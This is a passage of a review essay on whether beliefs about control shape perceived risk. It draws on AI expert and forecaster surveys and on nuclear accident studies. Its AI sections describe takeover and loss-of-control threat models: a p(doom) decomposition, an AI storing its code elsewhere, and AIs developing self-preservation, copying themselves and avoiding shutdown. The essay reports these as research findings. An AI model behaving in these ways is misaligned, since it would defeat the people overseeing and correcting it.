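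Researchers have two main theories of how trust might substitute for knowledge or control that people lack. In a study of 90 students, Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000) reported that trust was related to perceived risk only when people felt they knew little about a hazard, which suggests that people use trust as a shortcut when they lack knowledge. But when Pauer and colleagues repeated the test with their much larger sample, the link was slightly stronger among people who felt well informed (−0.18 against −0.15). Under the other theory, compensatory control, people who can't manage a threat themselves rely on powerful others to restore a sense of order. This fits Pauer and colleagues' tentative finding that people rely slightly more on trust when they lack personal control.

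Focus groups can reveal distrust that rating scales miss. Marris and colleagues held focus groups about what it means for people not to know the risks they face. Some participants said that knowledge gave them more choice and control over their exposure. Participants also felt strongly that people in government and companies deliberately hid risks from the public. A low rating for knowledge or control could therefore reflect a complaint about secrecy.

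However, trust overlaps with control, because the question about confidence in regulators comes close to measuring institutional control. If trust explains why personal control predicts worry, personal control may be standing in for institutional control. But trust also covers honesty and good intentions, which don't guarantee control. People might trust an AI company to tell the truth and still worry because it says it doesn't know how to stop its system.

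Psychometric researchers have largely accepted the criticism about trust. The original surveys had no questions about trust, but Marris and colleagues note that Slovic had addressed trust and feelings in later work.

### Benefits and general feeling

People also see less risk in things that benefit them. In Gregory and Mendelsohn's regressions, personal pleasure had coefficients of −0.37 for dread and −0.19 for perceived risk, and economic benefits had smaller effects in the same direction. Gregory and Mendelsohn conclude that people give a "net" risk rating, with some of the benefits already subtracted. If so, bicycles may seem safe partly because people enjoy riding them, not only because riders can steer and brake. Pleasure reduced perceived risk more for technologies than for products or activities, so someone who finds a chatbot useful might think AI less risky for that reason alone.

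Alhakami and Slovic, among others, found that people tend to give low risk ratings to things they rate as beneficial. To explain this, Finucane and colleagues proposed in 2000 that both ratings reflect people's general feeling about a technology, so those who like it see more benefit and less risk. The same could apply to control, since people might call a technology uncontrollable simply because they dislike it.

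Griffiths's (2015) thesis, *Judging dread*, provides some evidence for this view. Griffiths surveyed 1,838 people from 28 countries about hazards that included smoking, uranium mining, fossil fuels and nuclear reactor accidents. Some people answered neutrally worded questions and others answered emotionally worded versions. The wording mainly affected ratings of personal control and voluntary choice, and hardly changed ratings of how severe the consequences would be.

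There were exceptions. For fossil fuels, emotional wording also raised ratings of global catastrophe. In a separate task, people who read statements stressing a hazard's bad side judged the consequences as more serious than people who read statements stressing its benefits or playing down the harm. But the statements changed what people thought about as well as how they felt, so feeling may not explain the difference.

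If a few emotive words can shift a control rating, the rating partly measures feeling, and its correlation with dread is weaker evidence that lack of control causes fear. Griffiths instead interprets the results as a sign that control and choice are the emotional part of what psychometric researchers call dread, which would fit the view that lack of control itself makes people worry. The experiment doesn't show which interpretation is right, because it changed the wording and measured ratings of control without changing how much control people had.

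Feeling also includes more than fear. Sjöberg (2000) found in *Specifying Factors in Radiation Risk Perception* that fear was only weakly related to perceived risk. A person can dislike nuclear power and think it dangerous without being afraid of it.

### Interfering with nature

Another possibility is that people object to some technologies because they seem unnatural or immoral. Sjöberg (2000) tested this in two large surveys, one about nuclear waste and one about a nuclear disaster like Chernobyl. Belief that the technology tampers with nature predicted perceived risk much better than the traditional psychometric factors did. When Sjöberg put them all into one regression, the traditional factors lost most or all of their predictive power.

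Even so, Willis and colleagues report that the psychometric factors and this new one together explained only 28% of the variation in perceived risk in the nuclear waste survey and 20% in the other. And saying that nuclear power tampers with nature already condemns it. The answer may predict perceived risk because both express opposition to nuclear power, in which case it doesn't explain that opposition.

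Psychometric researchers can also reply that their method can include new characteristics. Sjöberg's own study of radiation risk added tampering with nature to an extended psychometric model, along with trust and people's attitudes to the technology.

Concern about tampering with nature could even be a stand-in for concern about lack of control. People may object to tampering because they expect it to set off changes that nobody can predict or reverse, which is a worry about technical controllability. Surveys could separate the two concerns by asking about a process that is highly unnatural but easy to stop, such as growing meat in a steel tank. If people find it nearly as risky as an unnatural process that nobody could stop, their objection has little to do with control.

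## AI experts and the view that judging control is part of judging the danger

On the third view, people judge how dangerous a technology is partly by whether they believe it can be controlled. An engineer who expects a reactor's shutdown system to fail would worry about a meltdown even without any special fear of helplessness. For a global catastrophe, the relevant beliefs are about whether institutions control the technology and whether controlling it is technically possible.

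The simplest version of the estimate has two parts:

chance of catastrophe = chance that something dangerous starts × chance that nobody stops it.

Suppose two experts agree that there is a 10% chance that an AI system will one day try to take power from humans. One thinks engineers and governments would have a 5% chance of failing to stop it, and the other thinks 60%. The first expert's estimate of catastrophe is therefore 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5%, and the second's is 0.10 × 0.60, or 6%. The second estimate is 12 times the first entirely because the experts disagree about control.

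If the first expert's confidence in control falls from 95% to 90%, the estimated danger doubles from 0.5% to 1%. The same five-point drop for the second expert, from 40% to 35%, raises the estimate only from 6% to 6.5%. Control makes no difference to someone who is sure that nothing dangerous will start. So even if the third view is right, trust in control and worry need not be closely correlated in a survey.

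Experts need to consider control separately more for AI than for most older hazards. In 1979, experts' risk ratings followed annual deaths. Death records for cars or surgery already reflect how often people prevent accidents, so those experts had little reason to consider control separately. There are no such records for an AI catastrophe.

The two-part formula leaves out what an AI would do if nobody could stop it. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, add this. "P(doom)" is an informal name for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or permanently disempower humanity. They divide it into four steps: AI that can do every economically valuable job better than humans arrives, it takes over the most important decisions, its goals are misaligned (incompatible with human flourishing), or its goals are good at first but nobody can correct them when they later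 go wrong. This gives

p(doom) = arrival × takeover × [misaligned + (1 − misaligned) × uncorrectable].

In one of Growiec and Prettner's scenarios, AI is certain to arrive and has an 80% chance of taking over, a 10% chance of being misaligned and a 10% chance of being uncorrectable, which gives a P(doom) of 15%. In another, AI is also certain to arrive but has a 30% chance of taking over, a 30% chance of being misaligned and a 50% chance of being uncorrectable, which gives 20%. Humans are much more likely to lose control in the first scenario, but doom is slightly less likely. Growiec and Prettner made up these numbers to match well-known people's overall estimates, and they know of no study that has asked experts about each step.

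### When extra dread counts control twice

Suppose a regulator thinks that AI and another technology each have a 6% chance of killing a million people, and that AI's chance is that high only because AI would be hard to stop. If the regulator then ranks AI as worse because it is hard to stop, the regulator has counted the same fact twice.

Sometimes the extra worry makes up for an incomplete estimate. If the 6% covers only a first disaster, it leaves out any later ones that the technology nobody can switch off may cause. The regulator would then be right to worry more about that technology, although it would be clearer to include later disasters in the estimate.

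People may also feel extra dread because they care who makes decisions as well as whether they survive. In the best outcome that Growiec and Prettner describe, a benevolent AI has taken over, the economy grows very fast and AI poses no extinction risk. Their scenario with the 80% chance of takeover implies about a 65% chance of this outcome. Someone who would hate to live under such an AI wants humans to govern themselves even if that makes nobody safer, and isn't overestimating the danger.

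People might worry more about a technology when they have no say over it, even if the danger is the same. They may value having a say for its own sake, or they may be counting control twice, once when they judge the danger and again when they decide how much to worry. To find out which, a researcher could ask what they would give up for a say that did not reduce the risk. If they would give up nothing, they were probably counting control twice.

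### What optimists and pessimists argue about

Experts often rely on premises about control in public debates about AI. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to extract arguments about AI from Lex Fridman Podcast interviews released from 2018 to March 2026. They found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. They then compared the arguments in pairs, looking for "root" disagreements, which don't depend on any other disagreement between the two speakers.

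On average, about 40% of the roots of disagreement in a pair were about causes, 26% were forecasts, and only 11% were about values. One pair was Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who thinks fears of catastrophe are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligent AI forever. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but Koçak and colleagues conclude that they disagree over whether people can keep advanced AI controllable as it develops.

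LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. He also expects people's own AI assistants to block manipulative AI systems, much as spam filters block junk mail. Yampolskiy replies that permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a century or more. He adds that a system that can modify itself could store parts of its code elsewhere, and that humanity would get no second chance after a fatal mistake. In the two-part formula, they disagree mainly about the chance that nobody stops a dangerous AI.

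Many other optimists argue that AI won't become dangerous in the first place, so their case doesn't rely on anyone stopping it. Pessimists argue mostly about loss of control, for example that AI will outpace human oversight. But ten optimistic speakers argued that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. Others said that AI lacks the drives that would make it dangerous, because it is designed rather than evolved. The argument about drives is still partly about control, since it assumes that designers can decide which drives an AI has.

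This is good evidence about how experts defend their views, but weaker evidence about how they formed them. As Koçak and colleagues acknowledge, the reasons people give for an opinion may differ from the reasons they came to hold it. A guest who has always found talk of extinction silly could come up with an argument about countermeasures when an interviewer asks.

### Tools that people can turn off

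*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey that asked AI experts directly about control. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 responded. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Some statements were about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

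Field identified two clusters of beliefs. People who see AI as a "controllable tool" tend to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. People who see it as an "uncontrollable agent" tend to expect AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation and to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The table shows each profession's average ratings for five of the statements.

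| Statement | Share who agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
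| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |

Safety researchers and academics differ by about 1.2 standard deviations on whether people could always turn an AI off. They disagree more only on the statement about overstated risks. They differ by only about a third of a standard deviation on whether AIs will develop a drive for self-preservation. This fits well with the view that judging control is part of judging the danger. However, safety researchers are also much less likely to think that AGI is too far away to worry about, so control can't explain the whole difference in worry.

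The comparison between industry and academia fits this pattern less well. Industry respondents trusted the off switch slightly less than academics did, yet were more inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated. If worry depended only on trust in the off switch, they would have been more worried than academics. The two-part formula may explain this, because industry respondents were also more likely to expect AIs to be tools without goals. Someone who doesn't expect an AI to resist has little reason to care whether the off switch always works.

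These differences may be due to chance, though. All the industry averages are consistent with only 14 people having answered. With a group that small, the standard error for the off switch is about 0.35, which is more than the gap of 0.22 between industry and academia. There were even fewer safety researchers: about ten according to Field's percentages, but probably only seven rated the statements, because all nine of the group's averages are multiples of one-seventh. The gap between the safety researchers and the academics is too large to be due to chance alone, but most of these safety researchers had taken part in the Cambridge fellowship that supported the study, so they may not be typical of their field.

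Calling the risks "overstated" is also an imperfect measure of worry. While 43% of respondents called catastrophic risks overstated, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them. Assuming the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. They may think that a 1% risk of catastrophe is serious and that people who put it at 50% are exaggerating.

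### Does learning about AI safety change minds?

Field suspects that much scepticism comes from not knowing the research. One concept in the survey was "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than humans. Among respondents who knew the concept well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

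Another concept was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to seek things like self-preservation, because these help with almost any goal. People who knew the concept better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation.

Field's abstract and table appear inconsistent on how many experts know this concept. According to the abstract, only 21% had heard of it. In the table, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, and the other 37% knew at least a little about it. The 21% seems to be the share who knew it well or fairly well. Most respondents still knew little about the concept, but fewer had never heard of it than the abstract implies.

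If unfamiliarity causes scepticism, reading about the risks should make experts more concerned. Field randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts:

- an excerpt on AI alignment by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher
- Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an older warning that focuses on other technologies
- part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which describes a vivid near-future scenario
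- a WIRED article about preventing malicious uses of AI, which did not mention AGI or extinction and served as the comparison

Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading the texts. Their answers moved slightly towards concern, but the changes were not statistically significant. They rated Russell's text the most convincing, though the differences between the texts' ratings were not significant either. Field thinks people's worldviews may be hard to shift.

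That may be right, but the experiment was too small to show it. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Reading an excerpt for a few minutes is also very different from knowing a research field well. None of the texts changed only beliefs about control, so even a clear effect would not have shown that control was the reason.

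### Why forecasters disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, has looked more closely at the reasons for disagreement. In its 2022 tournament on existential risks, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, meaning someone with an excellent forecasting record, gave 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

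*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up in April and May 2023 with 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. Over eight weeks, the two sides read background material, debated online and in video calls, and searched for questions whose answers might change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

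By the end, the median sceptic gave a 0.12% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, up from 0.10%. The median concerned participant gave 20%, down from 25%, so the final estimates differed by a factor of about 170. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

The two sides hardly disagreed about whether powerful AI would arrive. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Almost all of the gap therefore concerns what happens after that. Rosenberg and colleagues identify four main disagreements:

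- how long AI will take to become far more capable than humans in every relevant field
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction
- whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the dangers

Society's response is a matter of institutional control, and whether developers can prevent AI from having dangerous goals is partly a matter of technical control. The difficulty of killing everyone has much less to do with control. On whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 1% and 32%, so the gap narrowed to a factor of 32. Even this narrowing may partly reflect control, since some sceptics may have thought society would recover from such a disaster.

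The clearest disagreement about control was over timing. When asked what year they expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned participants gave a median answer of 2045 and the sceptics 2450. So the typical sceptic expected humans to share the world with very capable machines this century and to remain in charge for centuries afterwards.

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked participants how various discoveries would change their forecasts. If an independent evaluator found by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, the median sceptic's estimate of existential catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%. So believing that AI can be controlled seems to explain some of the sceptics' calm. But 1% is still far below the concerned group's forecast, so the sceptics must have had other reasons too.

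The concerned group's worry depended more on whether AI could be controlled technically. If researchers found a theoretical solution to the alignment problem, the problem of making AI reliably pursue human values, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 2%, while the median sceptic's would not change. One reason for the difference may be that the concerned side would choose the experts who judged whether the solution worked. A large fall in AI investment would halve the median sceptic's estimate, which suggests that sceptics were relying more on slow progress than on successful alignment research.

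It is impossible to say exactly how much of the gap comes from beliefs about control, because participants did not separately estimate the chance of stopping a dangerous AI. They were also chosen because they disagreed, so the study is good evidence about two opposing camps, but experts with less extreme views may disagree for different reasons.

### What the newest surveys add

One way to isolate the effect of control is to ask the same experts about the same danger with different safeguards. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) did this with 272 experts in late 2025. They rated 24 risks over three rounds and could revise their answers after seeing other people's reasoning. For each risk, they estimated the chance of a catastrophe within five years, such as one that killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion.

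In one scenario, companies and governments added no new protections against AI risks, and the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. In the other, companies and governments introduced "pragmatic mitigations", and only five risks remained above 10%. The chance of a catastrophe from competition between AI developers fell from 16.6% to below 10%. The chance from dangerous AI capabilities was 21.5% in the first scenario and still above 10% in the second.

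These results are strong evidence that experts take institutional control into account when they estimate danger. They also show that experts expect practical safeguards to be only partly effective, since the estimated chance of catastrophe stayed above 5% for every risk. But they don't explain why some experts worry more than others, because Saeri and colleagues gave everyone the same two scenarios, while in real life experts disagree about which scenario is more likely.

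The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) set a much higher threshold for catastrophe, the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Surveyed in May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 2% chance of AI causing such a catastrophe by 2100 if progress up to 2030 was slow, and 10% if it was rapid. Both optimists and pessimists said rapid progress was more dangerous because it leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. So experts' views on the speed of AI progress partly reflect their views about control.

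The same experts gave a median 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause a smaller disaster, one that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Yet even with rapid progress, their median estimate for a catastrophe on the larger scale by then was only 5%. The typical expert apparently expects most AI disasters to stay relatively small, either because people will contain them or because few could grow so large. Some forecasters expected early disasters to lead to protective rules before anything worse happened, while others were less sure.

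The median expert also gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. If beliefs about institutional control explain the disagreement, experts who expect early restrictions should give lower chances of catastrophe than those who don't. But they could also give higher chances, because people who expect AI to become dangerous soon have more reason to expect governments to intervene.

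Larger surveys of AI researchers show how much estimates vary but give less information about why. In 2023, a survey of 2,778 researchers asked some of them for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) notes that between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

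Before a public event at Harvard, the audience answered a similar question, and their mean answer was 50.5%. The two groups are hard to compare because the audience had chosen to attend a discussion of the subject and AI had improved in the meantime. The Harvard question also included the word "unimpeded" in brackets. If people took this to mean that nobody would intervene, they may have left out the chance of somebody stopping a dangerous AI.

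### Which comes first, trust in control or lack of worry?

Surveys show that experts who are confident that AI can be controlled tend to worry less about it. Their confidence may reduce their worry, or experts who aren't worried may assume that control is easy. Or people may choose careers that suit their existing views, then work with colleagues who share both their beliefs about control and their level of worry.

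The best evidence that trust in control reduces worry comes from people whose estimates changed. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public were taking AI risk more seriously. One went from 21% to 18% after concluding that the EU and the US would probably pass rules that reduced the risk. Three people is a very small sample, and people can be wrong about why they changed their minds. But their explanations match the results from Saeri and colleagues, whose experts gave lower estimates when they assumed better safeguards.

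There is less evidence that low worry makes control seem easy. This effect could explain why the experts in Field's survey who knew little about scalable oversight trusted the off switch more, since people who dismiss a danger have little reason to study how to stop it. But learning about oversight could also have convinced the other experts that turning off an advanced AI would be hard. Industry respondents trusted the off switch no more than academics did, which counts against a third explanation, that developers have an illusion of control and overestimate their power over the systems they build.

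Career choice probably explains part of the pattern. People who think that AI will be hard to control have an obvious reason to become safety researchers. By a rough calculation from Field's averages, the difference between safety researchers and everyone else would by itself produce a correlation of about 0.14 between trusting the off switch and calling catastrophic risks overstated. Field treated two beliefs as linked only if their correlation was at least 0.25, so career choice is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Separate correlations for each profession would make this easier to judge.

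Colleagues may then reinforce these views. In the forecasting study, the most informative question for each side was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of existential catastrophe by 2030, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%. Rosenberg and colleagues think this more likely reflects trust in those researchers' reasoning than pressure to conform. Either way, experts may get their beliefs about both control and catastrophe from the same group of people they trust.

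The forecasters predicted how their own estimates would change, which could help to separate these explanations. In 2023, the median sceptic gave a 1% chance that an evaluator would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, but expected such a finding to raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe tenfold. If an evaluator does find this and the sceptics' estimates hardly change, their earlier lack of worry probably didn't depend on a belief that people could control AI.

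## Nuclear power and nuclear weapons

The AI sceptics could only predict how a visible loss of control would change their minds. Researchers have some direct evidence about nuclear power because they surveyed people before and after real accidents.

A reactor disaster usually involves losing control of a machine, but a nuclear war could start with a president ordering an attack and every missile working as designed. People judging the risk from a reactor have to consider whether its operator, regulator and safety systems can keep the fuel cool and contained. For nuclear war, they also have to consider what leaders on each side will choose to do, which no single government controls.

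### How deadly people expected a reactor disaster to be

*Rating the Risks* asked people to estimate how many deaths each technology causes in an average year, and how many times higher the toll would be in a disastrous one. For nuclear power, the answers of almost 40% of respondents implied more than 10,000 deaths in a disastrous year, and those of over 25% implied at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study, an American technical analysis, had concluded that the worst credible accident, in the worst weather and near a dense population, would cause only 3,300 prompt deaths. It put the odds against such an accident in the following year at about 2,000,000 to 1, assuming 100 reactors.

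Part of the gap may be due to the word "prompt", because respondents could have included later deaths from cancer. The word "credible" also matters, because someone who distrusts the engineers has little reason to accept their limit on how bad an accident could be.

*Rating the Risks* attributes much or all of the mismatch between nuclear power's perceived risk and its annual deaths to this potential for disaster. So people who gave nuclear power extreme ratings for lack of control also expected an accident to be enormous. But the estimates covered only how deadly a disastrous year would be, not how likely respondents thought operators were to lose control.

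### Stress near Three Mile Island

Some of the best evidence that lack of control itself causes distress comes from people who lived near Three Mile Island. *Control and intrusive memories as possible determinants of chronic stress* linked residents' loss of control and frequent unwanted memories of the accident to stress that lasted several years. But the stress could also have made them feel less in control.

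Later changes fit this explanation less well. The plant restarted in 1985, having been shut down since the accident. *Psychological adaptation of residents following restart of Three Mile Island* (Prince-Embury and Rooney, 1995) reports on residents who had stayed in the area. Between 1985 and 1989, they came to feel less control, lost faith in experts and became more afraid of getting cancer, yet their psychological symptoms decreased. Prince-Embury and Rooney suggest that some residents were calmer because they had come to think of themselves as prepared for an emergency. If so, knowing what to do in an accident may have helped more than a general sense of control. Residents may also have got used to living near the plant.

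### Opinion before and after Chernobyl

The Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded in April 1986. Earlier that month, 22 graduate students in Pittsburgh had rated nuclear power for a study of risk. McDaniels (1988), in *Chernobyl's Effects on the Perceived Risks of Nuclear Power*, compared their answers with those of 55 Pittsburgh adults surveyed in late May, 19 of whom were students in the same programme. All ratings were on a scale from 1 to 7.

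| Rating of nuclear power | Students before | Students after | All 55 adults after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dread | 5.36 | 5.84 | 5.96 |
| Control | 2.59 | 2.74 | 2.49 |
| Overall risk | 4.00 | 4.36 | 3.92 |
| Likelihood that a mishap is fatal | 5.52 | 4.84 | 4.71 |

Dread seems to have risen while perceived control hardly changed, so control probably doesn't explain the increase. People also became less likely to think an accident would be fatal, perhaps because few deaths from Chernobyl had been documented by then.

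However, McDaniels used the standard psychometric scales, on which control mainly means personal control. McDaniels had expected the control ratings to stay about the same, because Chernobyl offered little new information about what an individual could do. People could have lost faith in operators and regulators without changing those ratings. The groups were also so small that the comparison between students could have missed a full-point change in the control ratings.

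Another survey suggests that an accident can make people think more about a danger without making the danger seem worse. *Effects of the Chernobyl accident on public perceptions* reports on a survey of 69 residents of southwestern Washington state about a nearby nuclear plant, taken five months before Chernobyl and again one month after it. They thought and talked about the plant more often afterwards, but their expectations that an accident would give them cancer or cause genetic damage fell.

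Reactions to Chernobyl also varied widely between countries. *Effect of the Fukushima nuclear accident on the risk perception of residents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2013) cites figures showing that opposition to nuclear power rose by more than 30 percentage points in Finland, Greece and Yugoslavia and by 12 to 18 points in Britain, France and Sweden, but hardly at all in the United States. One explanation it cites is that Americans may have thought a Soviet reactor had no relevance to their own. If so, they saw Chernobyl as evidence about Soviet control of reactors rather than about whether anyone could control one. But much less fallout reached the United States, so Americans also had less to fear from the accident itself.

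### Fukushima and trust in regulators

In March 2011, a tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The cooling systems failed and reactors melted down. Fukushima is a better test of institutional control than Chernobyl because researchers had asked people in several countries about trust or regulation before the accident.

Poortinga and Aoyagi (2013), in *Public Perceptions of Climate Change and Energy Futures*, compared national surveys from Japan and Britain. In Japan, the share who thought current rules were sufficient "to control nuclear power" fell from 19% in 2007 to 9% in July 2011. The share who would support new nuclear stations if they were safer also fell, from 41% to 30%, even though the question assumed a technical improvement. Perhaps people no longer believed promises of safer reactors, or had turned against nuclear power for other reasons. The Fukushima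 accident may not explain all of either fall, because the surveys were four years apart and an earthquake in 2007 had already caused a radioactive leak at another Japanese plant.

In Britain, by contrast, concern about nuclear power was lower in August 2011 than in 2005, and the share who wanted to close every station immediately had fallen from 15% to 11%. Before the accident, confidence in the government's regulation of nuclear power had risen from 32% in 2005 to 41% in 2010.

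Poortinga and Aoyagi suggest that British people blamed the Fukushima disaster on the earthquake and tsunami, which they didn't expect in Britain. Two independent investigations concluded that the disaster was man-made and preventable, but their findings may not have reached the British public. Research after Chernobyl had similarly found that people's attitudes to nuclear power were closely related to whether they blamed that reactor and its operators or nuclear technology in general. A visible loss of control may therefore cause lasting worry only if people think it could happen where they live. But people who already like nuclear power have a motive to blame an accident on local conditions.

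Huang and colleagues surveyed people living near the Tianwan nuclear plant in China, 300 in 2008 and another 368 within a month of the Fukushima accident. On five-point scales, perceived risk rose from 2.82 to 4.62, or about two standard deviations, while trust in the government fell from 3.15 to 2.81, or about a third of one. Even if trust and perceived risk were perfectly correlated, the fall in trust would predict a rise in perceived risk of only a third of a standard deviation. Most of the increase must have had other causes, such as seeing on the news what a meltdown looks like.

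In *How a Nuclear Power Plant Accident Influences Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, Visschers and Siegrist (2013) surveyed the same 790 people in Switzerland five months before Fukushima and again directly afterwards. Trust fell and people saw nuclear power more negatively, but trust was strongly linked to perceived risk in both surveys. People who had trusted the authorities more before the accident also tended to trust them more afterwards. This suggests that people's existing trust partly shaped how they interpreted the accident.

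### How long the worry lasted

In China, perceived risk, trust and acceptance had all partly returned to their pre-Fukushima levels three years after the accident, according to *The changing risk perception towards nuclear power in China* (2018). But residents were still more opposed to a nuclear plant in their own city than before the accident, and much less tolerant of serious incidents.

In Japan, the share of respondents concerned about nuclear safety fell between 2013 and 2016, from 68% to 57% in the region around Fukushima and from 67% to 55% elsewhere. *Risk Perceptions and Amplification Effects over Time* (2022) describes this as a return to near pre-disaster levels, but the 2010 survey did not include the question. The government introduced stricter safety standards in 2013, so the decline might reflect better institutional control, or just the passage of time since the 2011 disaster.

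Support for nuclear power in the United States is now at or near record levels. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* reports that 61% of Americans favoured it in March 2025, one point below the 2010 peak. Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* reports that about six in ten favour building more plants, up from 43% in 2020. Bisconti (2026), in *2026 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey*, found 77% in favour, though that survey asked a different question.

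Higher support doesn't necessarily mean people feel safer. Bisconti Research's *2025 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (2025) found that Americans thought nuclear plants much safer than they had in the 1980s and 1990s, but less safe than a decade earlier. Gallup links changes in support partly to energy prices. A majority opposed nuclear power only in 2016, when gas was cheap.

People may also accept a technology nationally while rejecting it nearby. Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) reports that a record 46% wanted more emphasis on nuclear power, but 53% opposed a plant in their area. Local opposition had weakened since 2001–2007, when opponents outnumbered supporters by 13 to 29 points. None of these questions measured perceived control, so the recovery in support is poor evidence that people now trust the industry to control its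 reactors.

### People who thought they could prevent nuclear war

In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, Fiske (1986) reviewed more than 50 studies and found that most people seldom worried about nuclear war and did nothing to prevent it. Yet people in a Pittsburgh survey put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetime at about one in three on average, and a Chicago sample put it at one in two. About 70% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving one as poor. The low level of worry counts against the idea that powerlessness makes people worry, because nuclear war should then have terrified almost everyone during the Cold War.

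In the early 1950s, 68% of Americans thought the military could protect them completely or at least prevent heavy damage. By the 1980s, people no longer believed this, but losing that belief in institutional control evidently did not leave most of them in constant fear.

Fiske's review also covers groups with unusual views about nuclear war. Some of the evidence comes from a 1983 study in which Tyler and McGraw compared antinuclear activists with survivalists, who prepared for war by building shelters or storing food.

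| Group | Could people prevent nuclear war? | Reported worry |
|---|---|---|
| Romanticists | Yes, human goodness will prevent it | Little |
| Altruistic fatalists | No | Little |
| Survivalists | No, but they could survive it | Little or none |
| Antinuclear activists | Yes, but they could not survive it | Sometimes more than other people |

Activists believed that citizens working together could influence governments, and they felt more control over their lives in general than other people did. Yet several studies found that they were also more worried or angry, although feeling able to act may have made them less hopeless.

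Survivalists were calm even though they thought war was likely. Believing they could survive may have reassured them, but it also meant they saw less danger to themselves, so their calm doesn't show that control has an effect separate from that of perceived danger. They also felt little control over their lives in general, so an overall sense of power probably doesn't explain their calm.

The fatalists thought nuclear war was quite possible and that nobody could stop it, but they were not very anxious. This is harder to reconcile with the view that lack of control itself causes worry. However, the survey was preliminary, and people who are less anxious by temperament may find fatalism easier to accept.

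Worry and activism probably affect each other. Worried people have more reason to join a campaign, and success may convince them that campaigning works. Believing that action can help may also let people keep thinking about a threat they would otherwise ignore. Fuld and Nevin (1988), in *Why Doesn't Everyone Work to Prevent Nuclear War*, argue that people who see no difference between acting and doing nothing may fail to recognise real threats, which would mean that powerlessness can reduce worry.

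*The Day After*, a 1983 American television docudrama about the aftermath of a nuclear war, provided a rough test of what happens when people are made to think about the threat. Viewers became more pessimistic about shelters, medical care and their own survival, and some became more worried. But the film had essentially no effect on how likely they thought war was, whether they trusted government leaders to handle it, or whether they felt able to influence policy. So worry can rise without a change in people's trust in leaders or sense of political influence. It may have risen because viewers were thinking about war more, because they now expected it to be worse, or both. The effects on emotion varied across studies, and the extra attention faded within weeks.

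Surveys since the Cold War also suggest that Americans seldom think about the threat. Lytle and Karl surveyed more than 1,500 people for *Understanding Americans' Perceptions of Nuclear Weapons Risk and Subsequent Behavior* and found that most did not think about the risk of nuclear weapons or a nuclear attack.

### Were nuclear crises under control?

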